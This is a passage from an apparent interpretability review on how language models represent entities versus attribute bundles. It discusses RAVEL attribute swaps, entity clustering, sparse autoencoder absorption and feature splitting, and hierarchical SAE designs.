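RAVEL, the attribute-swapping benchmark by Huang and colleagues described earlier, covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on held-out entities and on held-out prompt wordings. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new axes for the activation vector and swaps the values on some of them. The multi-task version also trains those axes so that the swap leaves other attributes unchanged.

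| What the researchers swapped | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Axes from DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Axes from multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These scores average how often a method makes the intended change and how often other answers stay the same. Leaving the model unchanged would score about 50, because the target would never change but all other answers would stay the same. Compared with that baseline, even the best method is only moderately successful, and the SAE does slightly worse.

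Some attributes were much easier to separate than others, which the averages don't show. Huang and colleagues could separate a city's language from its continent, but not its language from its country or its latitude from its longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model rather than from any one method. Separation also improved with depth. When the researchers swapped a city's country, the share of other answers that stayed the same rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, halfway through the model.

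Two attributes can be tangled for more than one reason. *SAEBench* (2025), which uses the test to compare SAEs, describes the ideal outcome as a model that places Paris in Japan but still says Parisians speak French. A model that inferred a city's language from its country would fail this test even if it stored the two separately, and the failure would be reasonable. Neither latitude nor longitude implies the other, but both are the same kind of number, so the model may use some of the same mechanisms for both.

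Later work has refined these results without overturning them. *MIB* (2025) finds that a city's country, continent and language can generally be located and separated, though less clearly in Llama 3. *C²R* (2026) reduces two known faults in SAE dictionaries but leaves the RAVEL score roughly unchanged. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) introduces a method that trails DAS in all six of its comparisons on the task. When that method reads a city's continent from the activations, it ranks the correct continent first on only 43.8 per cent of prompts.

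The swaps support a limited version of the coordinate picture, in which some attributes are separate and others move together. Multi-task DAS also exchanged more than a coordinate needs. It could use about 4 per cent of the vector, or roughly 160 dimensions, whereas six are enough to separate seven continents. The method may have used more dimensions than it needed, but 160 dimensions could also hold a good deal of information about which city the vector represents.

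### Do mentions of one person cluster?

Two different cities can share a country, a continent and a language, so a model needs some way to tell individuals apart. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025), which predates the paper on hierarchies, examines whether a model's vectors for different mentions of the same individual lie close together. The researchers used about 160,000 sentences and five models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Because these models read from left to right, the researchers entered each sentence twice and took the vector from the second copy, after the model had processed the whole sentence once.

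Researchers averaged the vectors of each entity's mentions and drew a cluster around that average. They then measured how many vectors in the cluster belonged to the entity and how many of the entity's mentions the cluster captured. On a score that combines both measures, where 1 is perfect, the models reached 0.8 to 0.9 for names that several entities share, such as Georgia the country and Georgia the US state. For entities with several different names, they reached 0.66 to 0.8. The clusters form in the early layers. In Llama 2 7B, the score for shared names rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8 of 32.

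These clusters appear in a 20-dimensional space that the researchers selected using the entity labels, with a method designed to separate entities. They applied the same method to static word vectors, which did much worse, so the method did not create the whole effect. However, they did not apply it to the random vectors. Running it on real activations with shuffled labels would show how much separation it can produce by itself.

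The thousands of entities in the study share 20 dimensions, so most of them can't have a dimension to themselves. They can still differ from one another, because even 20 yes-or-no values allow about a million combinations. On the identity view, each entity has its own component u, but its position in the shared dimensions could equally be a combination of attribute values. Clustering shows that a model distinguishes individuals, but the model could do this without storing each of them separately.

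Better-separated vectors were only slightly more useful to the model. Sakata and colleagues put an entity's vector into a prompt and asked Llama 2 13B which of two entities the vector meant, such as San Diego or San Francisco. The model was right about 74 per cent of the time when the vectors came from early layers, but its accuracy on an entity correlated only weakly (0.18) with how well that entity's mentions clustered.

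### Famous names and obscure ones

In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested how much of a name a single vector encodes. They took the vector at the last token of a name, such as "tower" in "Eiffel tower", and fed it back into the model in place of a word. They also gave the model a second vector, trained once for each layer, to prompt it to write out the full name.

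| Text to recover (Phi-2) | Vector alone | Vector and original passage |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 64% | 93% |
| Random three-token sequences | 9% | 19% |

Success depended more on how often a name appears in a large collection of training text than on how many tokens the name has. One vector was usually enough for common names, but for rare ones the model often needed the original passage, from which it could copy the name.

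Morand and colleagues conclude that models have special mechanisms for entities. But familiarity could also explain much of the gap, because a name like "Eiffel tower" is a fixed phrase, while a random sequence of three tokens rarely recurs. Common phrases that don't name anything, such as "for the first time", would make a fairer comparison.

In some errors, the model got the general kind of entity right but the individual wrong. Given the vector for Roberto Mancini, it wrote "Carlo Mazzone", another Italian from football. For the Norwegian biathlete Ole Einar Bjørndalen, it wrote "Bjorn Dæhlie", close to the name of a Norwegian cross-country skier, and for the Chinese city of Wenchang, it wrote "Changsha", another Chinese city. (The test counts any change of name as an error, so it also counted "Yangon" for Rangoon, though they are the same city.)

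This could mean that models store famous people as individuals and represent the rest by category, with a few attributes added, but the errors don't establish it because the model had to produce some name. It would name a particular manager whether the vector encoded only "Italian football manager" or identified Mancini but sat close to Mazzone's.

The test also requires the vector to single out the person and the model's weights to supply the rest of the name. A rare name could fail at the second step even if the vector identifies its bearer. In a further experiment, Morand and colleagues showed that they could train a vector to make the model write almost any name of reasonable length. The space can therefore represent rare names, but models seem not to use this capacity when they can copy the name from the text instead.

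Another of their results hints that models represent a name partly separately from the facts about its bearer. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to recover but related facts, such as a landmark's country, harder to recover. A model may therefore still encode an individual's attributes even when the name is hard to recover.

The results also don't require a sharp line between famous and obscure people. Recovery improves with frequency, which also fits the weighted average from Kapatsinski's work, in which a word's own record counts for more as the word becomes more common. A common name's vector would then depend mostly on its own record, and a rare name's vector would be closer to those of similar people.

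The two-choice test from Sakata and colleagues could distinguish failing to regenerate a person's name from failing to encode the individual. A researcher would pair people of the same nationality and profession, some famous and some obscure, put one person's vector into the prompt, and ask the model which of the two it represents. If the model did well on obscure people whose names it couldn't regenerate, their vectors would identify them as individuals. If it did well on famous people but no better than chance on those obscure people, the division between stored individuals and general categories would have much better support.

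## Can dictionary learning tell an entity from a bundle of attributes?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be used to study how a model represents entities without anyone choosing the entities or attributes in advance. But an SAE latent that is active only for elephants would not show that the model represents elephants separately from their attributes. Lucius Bushnaq, who also criticized Park and colleagues' claim about right angles, constructed an example in which every animal is only a bundle of attributes, yet an SAE would probably learn one latent per animal.

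### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Bushnaq's imaginary model has fifty attribute directions, such as size, furriness and tail length. It represents a thousand animals, each as a fixed combination of those attributes, so all the animal vectors lie in a fifty-dimensional space. Some of the model's circuits (small parts that each do one job) use the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others use the attribute directions. One might use furriness to predict allergic reactions, and the size direction might also apply to houses and economies.

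Both kinds of circuit can work. Two random directions in fifty dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√50, or 0.14, in absolute value. A circuit that reads the elephant direction so gets 1 from an elephant and usually a value near zero from another animal. The closest of 999 animals with random directions would typically give only about 0.4, though real animals such as lions and tigers would be closer together.

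A smaller version shows the problem. Suppose size and furriness are at right angles, and "bear" is 0.8 of size plus 0.6 of furriness. There are then two ways to write the activation vector for a bear:

x = 1 × bear

x = 0.8 × size + 0.6 × furriness

The circuits read 1 for bear, 0.8 for size and 0.6 for furriness. A dictionary with all three entries can't use these values as its strengths, because the weighted entries would add up to 2x instead of x. Halving the strengths to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 gives the right total, but no circuit reads those values.

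In the full example, the choice of dictionary determines which circuits look simple. The table counts the entries each circuit would appear to depend on.

| Dictionary | Circuit for facts about elephants | Circuit that reads size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | 1 | up to 1,000 |
| 50 attributes | 50 | 1 |
| Both, at half strength | 51 | up to 1,001 |

Bushnaq concludes that researchers often assume that each feature is a single number and that a dot product can read it, and then also assume, without noticing, that the activation vector is the sum of all the features. The imaginary model satisfies the first two assumptions but not the last.

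An SAE trained on this model would probably learn the animals, since it could then describe most vectors with one active latent instead of fifty. A theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) also favours the animals. It covers vectors that are exact sums of at most K entries from a well-behaved dictionary. If every combination of K entries occurs, with enough variety in their strengths, any smaller dictionary that is also exact must use at least 2K entries for some vectors. When texts mention one animal at a time, K is 1, and the thousand animals are the "atomic" features. But the theorem concerns the most economical description of the vectors, and half the circuits in this model read something other than the animals.

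### Is there an elephant apart from its attributes?

Critics replied that such a model doesn't really represent the concept of an elephant. If an elephant is only the sum of its attributes, a tiny, furry, pink elephant with no trunk has the same vector as a rabbit with those attributes. To tell them apart, the model would need a label direction for "elephant" (the u of the identity view), roughly at right angles to everything else. Without this label, the critics argued, the attributes are the basic units, and dictionary learning should find them.

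Bushnaq answered that the model can add "tiny" to "elephant". If elephants have a size coefficient of 0.14, the sum has a component of 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 along both the "elephant" and "tiny" directions, so both circuits still respond. Alternatively, the model can store tiny elephants as a new animal with its own point. Bushnaq conceded that the model can't set every attribute freely and still have an elephant. But a scheme with random directions can also handle only about √50, or roughly seven, attributes at once.

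This reply works better for minor attributes than for defining ones. The figure of 0.14 is an average, since the squares of an elephant's fifty coefficients add up to 1, but elephants are unusually large, so their size coefficient could be well above it. If it were 0.5, both readings would fall to 0.5, not far above what an unrelated animal might give. Exceptions to a defining attribute are therefore the hardest for this model to represent.

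The sum also behaves like a prototype plus a deviation. Bushnaq noted that a "cute rabbit" is represented as a little cuter than "cute" alone, because the sum still includes the rabbit's usual cuteness. In a frame, the new value would replace the usual one.

Another critic imagined fine-tuning the model on the Scrabble score of each animal's name. The old circuit for "elephants are afraid of mice" would still respond to the original bundle of attributes, while new circuits would respond to that bundle plus a Scrabble score. Unless the old and new circuits also shared a label that was not itself a fact about elephants, the critic argued, it would be hard to describe the new model with a tool that had called the original bundle "elephant".

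Bushnaq thought that a good tool should report two related but different directions, and that fine-tuning could also shift an entity's direction in an ordinary model. The shift in this example would be small. If the Scrabble attribute has a coefficient of 0.14, the cosine between the old and new bundles is 0.99, and after fifty such additions it is still 0.71. So fine-tuning on one fact would hardly reveal a missing label, although fine-tuning on many might.

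Bushnaq also described a version with labels, in which the animals occupy a hundred dimensions, fifty for attributes and fifty for random label directions, and argued that the problem remains. Whether it does depends on what the circuits read. A dictionary of a thousand labels and fifty attributes reconstructs these vectors without counting anything twice. It matches the circuits if those for elephant facts read only the label. If they read the whole elephant vector, and its label and attribute parts are equally long, half of their input comes from the attributes and the dictionary no longer matches them.

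One of the critics had already pointed out why a circuit might do this. If the training data contains no pink elephants, nothing forces the model to separate "elephant" from "elephant and grey". Researchers could test for this by keeping an elephant's label, swapping its attributes for a rabbit's, and asking the model whether the animal is afraid of mice.

### The shortest description of a very cute bunny

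Another proposal in the same discussion was to use the shortest description of each case. A very cute bunny would be "bunny + 0.2 cute". If it takes 10 bits to name one of the 1,050 animals and attributes and 5 bits to give a strength, this description takes 30 bits, while listing all fifty attribute values takes 250.

The description "bunny + 0.2 cute" is a prototype plus a deviation, justified by economy, as in Collins and Quillian's semantic network. However, the shortest description of a vector can omit features the model uses. The allergy circuit still responds to the bunny's furriness, which this description leaves out.

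Usefulness for controlling a model doesn't determine which dictionary to choose either. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) considers a task where a model must identify which of two named people receives something. One possible dictionary has an entry for each name. Another has an entry for each gender and a small correction for each name, so "Mary" is "female name" plus whatever distinguishes Mary from other female names. Changing a name takes one replacement in the first dictionary and two in the second, so they are almost equally good for controlling the model.

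They would look very different to someone searching for a "Mary" latent, though. If the "female name" entry is three times as long as Mary's correction and at right angles to it, the full vector for Mary has a cosine of 0.95 with that entry and only 0.32 with the correction. The person searching would find the "female name" entry and might wrongly conclude that the dictionary doesn't distinguish individual women.

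### When the data leave the choice open

Toy models let researchers compare the features a dictionary learns with features they chose themselves. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) used two pairs of features, which we can think of as red or green and circle or triangle. Each example had one colour and one shape. A small network compressed these four features into two dimensions, with red opposite green and circle opposite triangle, and the researchers trained SAEs on the resulting two-dimensional vectors.

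The SAEs mostly learned the combinations, such as "red circle", whatever the learning rate or sparsity penalty. They still did so in some runs even when 75 per cent of the examples contained only a colour or only a shape.

Commenters objected that nothing in the data identified colours and shapes as the original features. Someone could have generated the same points by starting from the combinations, so an SAE that finds four combinations has arguably succeeded. The variance is equal in every direction, so one commenter was wrong to call the diagonals the data's principal directions, but the commenter's argument about the penalty is sound. The penalty on these SAEs increases with the total strength of their active latents. If red and circle are at right angles and each has strength 1, the total is 2 with two separate latents and √2 with one diagonal latent.

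The table extends this calculation to the three kinds of data, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1 and perfect reconstruction.

| Examples | Average cost, original features | Average cost, combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape equally strong | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Colour and shape vary independently | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Independent, and 75% have only one | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The objection therefore explains the first two results but not the last. Once most examples contain a single feature, the original features give a lower loss, so an SAE that still learns combinations has failed to find the best solution. Training in only two dimensions may be unusually likely to fail in this way.

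Animals are closer to the first two rows, because texts about penguins seldom separate being a penguin from not flying. A dictionary that combines the two may summarize the data fairly, even if the model can separate them when a task requires it.

The number of latents an SAE is allowed to activate at once also matters. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports results from a toy model with fifty correlated features, about eleven of them active at a time. An SAE allowed the right number of active latents recovered the features exactly, but with too few or too many it learned mixtures of them. Bushnaq's example has no single right number, because an elephant can be counted as one active animal feature or fifty active attribute features.

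Hierarchies introduce another ambiguity, which affects birds directly. Let b be a direction for birds and d the penguin's deviation, with strengths s and t. Peng and colleagues use the identity

s b + t d = (s + λt) b + t (d − λb)

The two sides are equal for any λ. With s = t = 1 and λ = 0.5, a penguin becomes 1.5 of "bird" plus an adjusted deviation. Peng and colleagues consider only λ ≥ 0, for which both latents stay active on the same texts. But if s and t are always equal, λ = −1 also works, and the penguin becomes zero of "bird" plus one latent for the whole penguin. Sparsity favours this solution because it needs one active latent instead of two. A "bird" latent that does not activate on penguins is an example of what researchers call absorption.

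The same vectors are compatible with a "bird" latent having a strength of 0, 1 or 1.5 on penguins, so its strength is a poor measure of how typical penguins are of birds in the model's representations.

The size of the dictionary also affects whether a category appears in it. According to Peng and colleagues, an SAE with room for only one latent about pets learns a blend of pets, dogs and cats. With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent covers all pets. With room for three, it can learn pets, dogs and cats separately. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. On average, the two largest sizes were best at recovering every level of three hierarchies, including one of biological species. This result is encouraging for finding categories, but because of the identity above, it doesn't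 show whether the penguin latent represents a penguin or how a penguin differs from birds in general.

### Clusters as a dictionary

The simplest dictionary has one active entry at a time. K-means clustering works this way if we treat each cluster's mean as an entry and replace every activation vector with the nearest mean. This is a prototype account with no deviations. SAEs generalise k-means. In an illustration with 100 points drawn from three clusters, *SplInterp* (2025) reports that an SAE had a lower error than k-means, but a higher error than a method that also allowed each cluster one direction of variation.

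In an informal experiment, one researcher compared k-means with existing SAEs on the 512-dimensional activations of Pythia-70M. With about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters, k-means explained 72 to 87 per cent of the variance in two layers, which is comparable to basic SAEs but below better ones, which often exceed 90 per cent. The clusters seemed to group related words and contexts, although the researcher only skimmed them.

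The researcher did not consider the result evidence for or against SAEs. An earlier version had reported up to 90 per cent for clustering because it calculated explained variance differently. The SAEs may have been weak, and someone who tried to reproduce the result got only about 60 per cent. On GPT-2, the same person got about 87 per cent with clusters and 95 per cent with an SAE that used 32 latents at a time.

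The researcher also got 70 to 85 per cent on random data, but warned that the code was unchecked. If the random data were Gaussian noise spread evenly over 512 dimensions, the result must be wrong, because 16,000 clusters can explain at most about 4 per cent of such noise in new samples. If a few directions contain most of the variance, 70 per cent is possible.

Real activations often have that shape. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten models, including Pythia-70M, and found that a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers. The share was above 78 per cent in all but two models, both Gemma. A few extremely large values cause this; they help the model direct its attention but carry little information about the text's content. If the activations in the clustering experiment were similar, k-means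 could have scored nearly as well by capturing that one direction and almost nothing about words. SAE scores have the same problem. One SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left a third of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

A high score is weak evidence of correct features even without a dominant direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

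The design of an SAE can also determine in advance whether it finds attributes or prototypes. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that in two common designs each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, like Xiong's attributes. In SpaDE, the paper's own design, a latent's strength depends on how close the input is to a learned prototype compared with the others. On artificial clusters that no flat boundary could isolate, SpaDE had latents that identified a cluster perfectly, while the flat-boundary designs scored at most about 0.5 out of 1. SpaDE therefore suits data made of compact clusters, but when it finds prototypes in a language model, the result comes partly from its encoder, which can only compare inputs with prototypes.

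### Decomposing the weights

To avoid this problem, Bushnaq suggested splitting the model's weights into parts and seeing which directions each part reads. The parts would have to add up to the weights, not to the activation vector, so one part could read "elephant" and another "size" without counting the elephant twice. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) demonstrated the approach on toy models, where the parts implied more directions than the activation space has dimensions.

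*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) has since applied a successor method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Each part reads one direction and writes another. On any given text, as few parts as possible should matter, and removing the rest in any combination should leave the output nearly unchanged. This last requirement rules out a trivial solution, a lookup table with a separate part for every training example. Such a table resembles an exemplar theory and would reproduce every training output without revealing anything about how the model works.

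The decomposition only partly meets the requirement. The researchers searched for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant parts and measured how much removing them changed the model's predictions. The change was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, where 0 means no change. They acknowledge that a short description of the weights in use is not the same as a short description of the computation, so the method still has the difficulty with the cute bunny.

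Their detailed case studies concern pronouns and closing brackets, not entities, so Bushnaq's animals remain hypothetical. Researchers could test the question directly by training a small model on invented animals, some of which have identical attributes but different histories. The model would need an animal's label to recall its history, but only its attributes to answer questions about size or fur. If the decomposition found parts that read labels and parts that read attributes, researchers could check whether the parts that recall histories read the label alone or together with the animal's usual attributes.

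## What have sparse autoencoders found in real models?

SAEs trained on real models contain latents for individual entities, categories and attributes. One dictionary for GPT-2 small has latents for Einstein, Edison, Tokyo and Paris, and another for famous scientists and philosophers. A smaller dictionary for the same model has a latent for Germany and Germans. As with the elephants in Bushnaq's imaginary example, an "Einstein" latent doesn't by itself show that the model represents more than a bundle of attributes.

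### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether latents divide into smaller parts. Every latent has a direction, which is a vector like any other, so a second SAE can take these directions as its data. They trained such a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 directions from one GPT-2 small dictionary. It had 2,304 entries, or meta-latents, and used about four of them per latent. Leaving out a constant vector, its description of the Einstein latent is

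Einstein ≈ 0.31 science + 0.30 famous people + 0.25 astronomy + 0.21 German + 0.20 electricity + 0.19 capital E

The latent for rugby splits into sports activities, words starting with R, Ireland and sports leagues. The latent for the Android operating system splits into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. So the parts mix meaning with spelling and loose association. The parts for Einstein include "electricity" but not "relativity", probably because relativity is too rare to have its own entry when there are only 2,304.

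To check that the parts were informative, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they came from. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so it only had to distinguish Einstein from an unrelated concept such as rugby, not from a similar person such as Edison.

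The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5 per cent of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the latents have a lot in common. The other 45 per cent might be what is unique to each entity (the u of the identity view), or further attributes that the meta-SAE had no room for. An experimenter could put only the Einstein latent's six parts into the model, then only the remainder, and ask the model each time who the text is about. If the remainder alone produced "Einstein", it would contain more than noise.

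### Is Einstein a scientist plus deviations?

The parts for Einstein look more like an unordered list than a prototype plus deviations. "Science" and "famous people" have almost the same strength, and nothing marks either as the category. If the model stored a typical scientist and Einstein's departures from it, we might expect one large "scientist" part and several smaller corrections.

The method partly guarantees this result, though. An SAE's strengths can't be negative, so a meta-SAE can't describe a penguin as "bird minus flight" and would need a separate "flightless" entry. A sum also has no order, so "science + German" could mean a scientist who departs from the norm by being German, a German who departs from the norm by being a scientist, or simply two attributes.

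The latents for "talk" look more like a category plus deviations. A dictionary with 24,576 latents had a general "talk" latent with a single part, "talking or speaking". In a dictionary twice the size, this latent split into seven. The latents for "talk" as a noun, at the start of a sentence and in phrases like "let's talk about" all kept the original part and added others, such as "verbs used as nouns". However, the researchers trained this meta-SAE on dictionaries of eight sizes at once. Broad latents recur in several sizes, so the training favored giving the general "talk" its own entry.

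The groups may also reflect how meanings are arranged, without being units that the model uses. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* describes a hypothetical space in which sentences with similar meanings are close together. A sentence about blue boats would be near sentences about other blue things and other boats. Any good space of this kind would contain both clusters, and an SAE would probably find them even if the model didn't compute with them. Einstein would likewise be near both other scientists and other Germans.

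### New information or a new mixture?

Leask and colleagues also compared GPT-2 dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents by moving latents between them, a method they call SAE stitching. If adding a latent from a larger SAE reduces the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent supplies missing information and is called novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. This second kind, called a reconstruction latent, can replace similar latents in the smaller SAE.

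They sorted latents by direction because testing every combination would take too long. For GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its cosine with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. In one dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel compared with a dictionary half the size. One of these was a latent for "make sure", whose nearest counterparts had cosines of about 0.3. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete. Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

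A latent that counts as novel can still be a mixture of others. The Einstein latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in a 3,072-latent dictionary is 0.39, so it would count as novel under the 0.7 rule. But its nearest neighbours in that dictionary are latents for physics, science, famous people and Germany, nearly the same parts the meta-SAE split it into. An equal mixture of three directions at right angles to each other has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each, so many mixtures would count as novel. A penguin latent that appears only in large dictionaries could be a new combination of "bird", "flightless" and "Antarctic".

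### Making Tokyo speak French

If the parts are real attributes, changing one should change the model's answer about that attribute. In an informal test on GPT-2 small, the same researchers tried to give Tokyo some of Paris's attributes. They first replaced the whole Tokyo latent with the Paris latent. Then they edited the Tokyo latent's parts, removing "city", "names starting with T" and "references to Japan" and adding a part for features of Romance languages. The table shows the log-odds of Tokyo's answer against Paris's, calculated from the probabilities they reported. A positive number means Tokyo's answer was more likely.

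| Attribute | Unmodified model | Whole latent replaced | Parts edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country (Japan or France) | 5.8 | −9.3 | 1.0 |
| Language (Japanese or French) | 6.8 | −4.3 | −1.3 |
| Continent (Asia or Europe) | 2.4 | −1.3 | 1.2 |
| Currency (yen or euro) | 3.8 | −0.9 | −1.8 |

Replacing the whole latent changed all four answers. After editing the parts, the model answered that Tokyo speaks French and uses the euro but is still in Japan. This edit was more selective, but it still lowered the odds of Japan over France from about 325 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. Surprisingly, Japan stayed ahead even though the edit had removed "references to Japan", probably because the model still had information about Tokyo in parts of its activations that the edit didn't touch.

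The researchers found this edit by trying every combination of the two cities' parts, so it is a best case. Some successful edits made little sense. For example, adding a part for words containing "us" made the model place Tokyo in France. The experiment shows that a latent's parts can affect different facts to different degrees, but not that each part encodes one attribute.

### Latents that mix unrelated meanings

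A latent can combine attributes of one entity, such as Einstein being a scientist, German and famous, but it can also combine things that don't belong together. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) describes a GPT-2 large latent for the word "too" that was active both when the word meant "excessively" and when it meant "also". A latent for "let" was active for suggestions ("Let's go"), changes of topic ("Let me now turn to") and permission.

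To discourage such blends, Levinson trained a meta-SAE alongside the main one and penalised the main SAE for any latent whose direction the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. With this penalty, each of the two senses of "too" and the three uses of "let" got its own latent. The overall gains were small. A measure of how often latents are active together fell 7.5 per cent, while reconstruction error rose 9.3 per cent. Another model used descriptions of the latents to tell real examples from altered ones, and its score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 51.6 per cent of matched latents improved.

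The penalty applies to legitimate combinations, such as the Einstein latent, as well as to confused latents, because both are easy to rebuild. Levinson accepts that Einstein may warrant a separate latent. For birds, the penalty would push any shared component out of the separate robin and penguin latents. This might produce one "bird" latent plus deviations, or it might just distort the directions. At its strongest setting, the penalty made latents activate together more often.

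### Why a "bird" latent can miss penguins

A general latent often fails to activate on cases that it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed this with the first letters of words. One latent in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B appears to mean "starts with S", and identifies such words with an F1 score of 0.81. But it isn't active on "short", where a latent for that particular word is active instead.

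The model still represents the fact that "short" starts with S, but the specific "short" latent has absorbed part of this information from the general "starts with S" latent. The "short" latent's direction has a component along the "starts with S" direction that is about a fifth as large as the general latent's. The "short" latent is also about five times as strong on this word, so it contributes about as much. When Chanin and colleagues switched this latent off, the model's preference for the correct first letter dropped sharply. When they first removed the latent's "starts with S" component and then switched off the rest, the effect disappeared.

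They then reproduced absorption in artificial data whose features they had chosen. One feature, which we can call "bird", was present in 25 per cent of examples. Another, "penguin", was present in 5 per cent, always together with "bird". A dictionary with separate latents for the two features and one with absorption both reconstruct these data perfectly, but their sparsity penalties differ.

| Example | Share of examples | Penalty, separate latents | Penalty, absorption |
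|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Bird and penguin | 5% | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average over all examples | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Absorption costs less, and it is what the SAE learned. To produce the gap, the bird latent only has to subtract the penguin feature b′ from the bird feature b when it reads a vector x:

strength = x · (b − b′)

If b and b′ are orthogonal unit vectors, this is 1 when x = b and 0 when x = b + b′. The SAE recovered both features correctly when they occurred independently.

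Every penguin example contained the bird feature, so the rule "birds, except penguins" comes from the dictionary, not the data. Someone who saw only the latents could easily mistake a "bird" latent that doesn't activate on penguins for evidence that the model treats penguins as poor examples of birds or stores them as exceptions.

We could tell absorption from typicality by comparing birds that differ in how common they are. If the bird latent tracks typicality, it should be strong on robins and weak on penguins and cassowaries. Absorption should affect birds common enough to have their own latents, so the bird latent might be inactive on robins and penguins but active on cassowaries. A probe for "bird" that works equally well on all three would also be evidence of absorption.

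Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity didn't remove it. None of the SAEs identified words' first letters as well as a linear probe did. SAEs with few active latents tended to miss more words that start with a given letter, while those with many tended to wrongly include more words.

### One feature, many latents

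Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which one general latent becomes several specific ones in a larger dictionary. For example, one Gemma dictionary has separate latents for words starting with capital L and lowercase l. This split does little harm because the two latents together cover the whole category. With absorption, a general latent appears to cover its whole category but misses some members.

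A large dictionary may replace one latent for birds with many for particular kinds. This splitting doesn't by itself show that models store exemplars, because it can also happen when a feature varies along more than one dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove this in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Suppose the feature's values lie on a circle and the SAE uses one latent at a time. Each latent can only approximate vectors close to its own direction, so the SAE needs 32 latents to keep every error below 10 per cent of the vector's length. If the values lie on the surface of a sphere, it needs at least 399. If the SAE can use two latents at once, four are enough to represent the circle exactly.

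The number of latents an SAE needs to cover a smoothly varying space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If birds varied smoothly in size, flight and habitat, an SAE could cover them with hundreds of narrow latents that look like stored cases, even though the model represented them with only three coordinates. Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that the usual sparsity penalty pushes an SAE towards this kind of solution. Their alternative gives each dictionary entry several dimensions instead of one direction, which reduced feature splitting and absorption in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

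### Building the hierarchy in

Another solution is to force the dictionary to keep its general latents. Matryoshka SAEs, introduced in 2025, must reconstruct each activation vector several times, first with a small part of the dictionary and then with larger parts that include it. If a general latent stopped activating on penguins, the small part could not reconstruct the activation vectors for penguins.

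A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which latents are parents and which are children. Researchers usually work this out afterwards by checking whether the supposed parent is active whenever the child is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can pair unrelated latents. A latent for times, such as "weekdays" and "morning", passed perfectly as the parent of a latent that was active on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was also weakly active on those words. Another latent, which had no clear meaning, was active on 20 per cent of all text, so most other latents counted as its children.

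Cao and colleagues therefore add a second requirement. They train a probe to recognise when the child is active, and require the child's and parent's directions to both roughly align with the probe. If a penguin's vector is the sum of a bird direction and a penguin direction that are equal in length and at right angles to each other, each has a cosine of 0.71 with the sum, and both pass.

Their Tree SAE builds in the hierarchy by assigning each child a parent and allowing the child to be active only when that parent is. The SAE must also reconstruct the activations from the top level alone, then from the top two levels, and so on. In GPT-2 small, it had substantially more parent–child pairs that met both requirements than the other designs, and it matched Matryoshka SAEs at reducing absorption. A third design, the matching pursuit SAE, makes children orthogonal to their parents, like the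 category vectors of Park and colleagues. It reconstructed activations best but had more splitting and absorption than a standard SAE.

*Digging Deeper* (2026) uses a similar structure. Each top-level latent has its own small dictionary, which contributes only when that latent is active.

These designs describe entities as a category plus deviations partly because their structure requires it. Suppose a "bird" parent is the only active latent at its level and always has strength 1. The direction that best reconstructs all birds is then their mean, and the children reconstruct the deviations from it. This would happen even if the language model stored only attributes. The "bird" parent also has to be active whenever a penguin child is, so its activity on penguins can't show that the language model treats them as birds.

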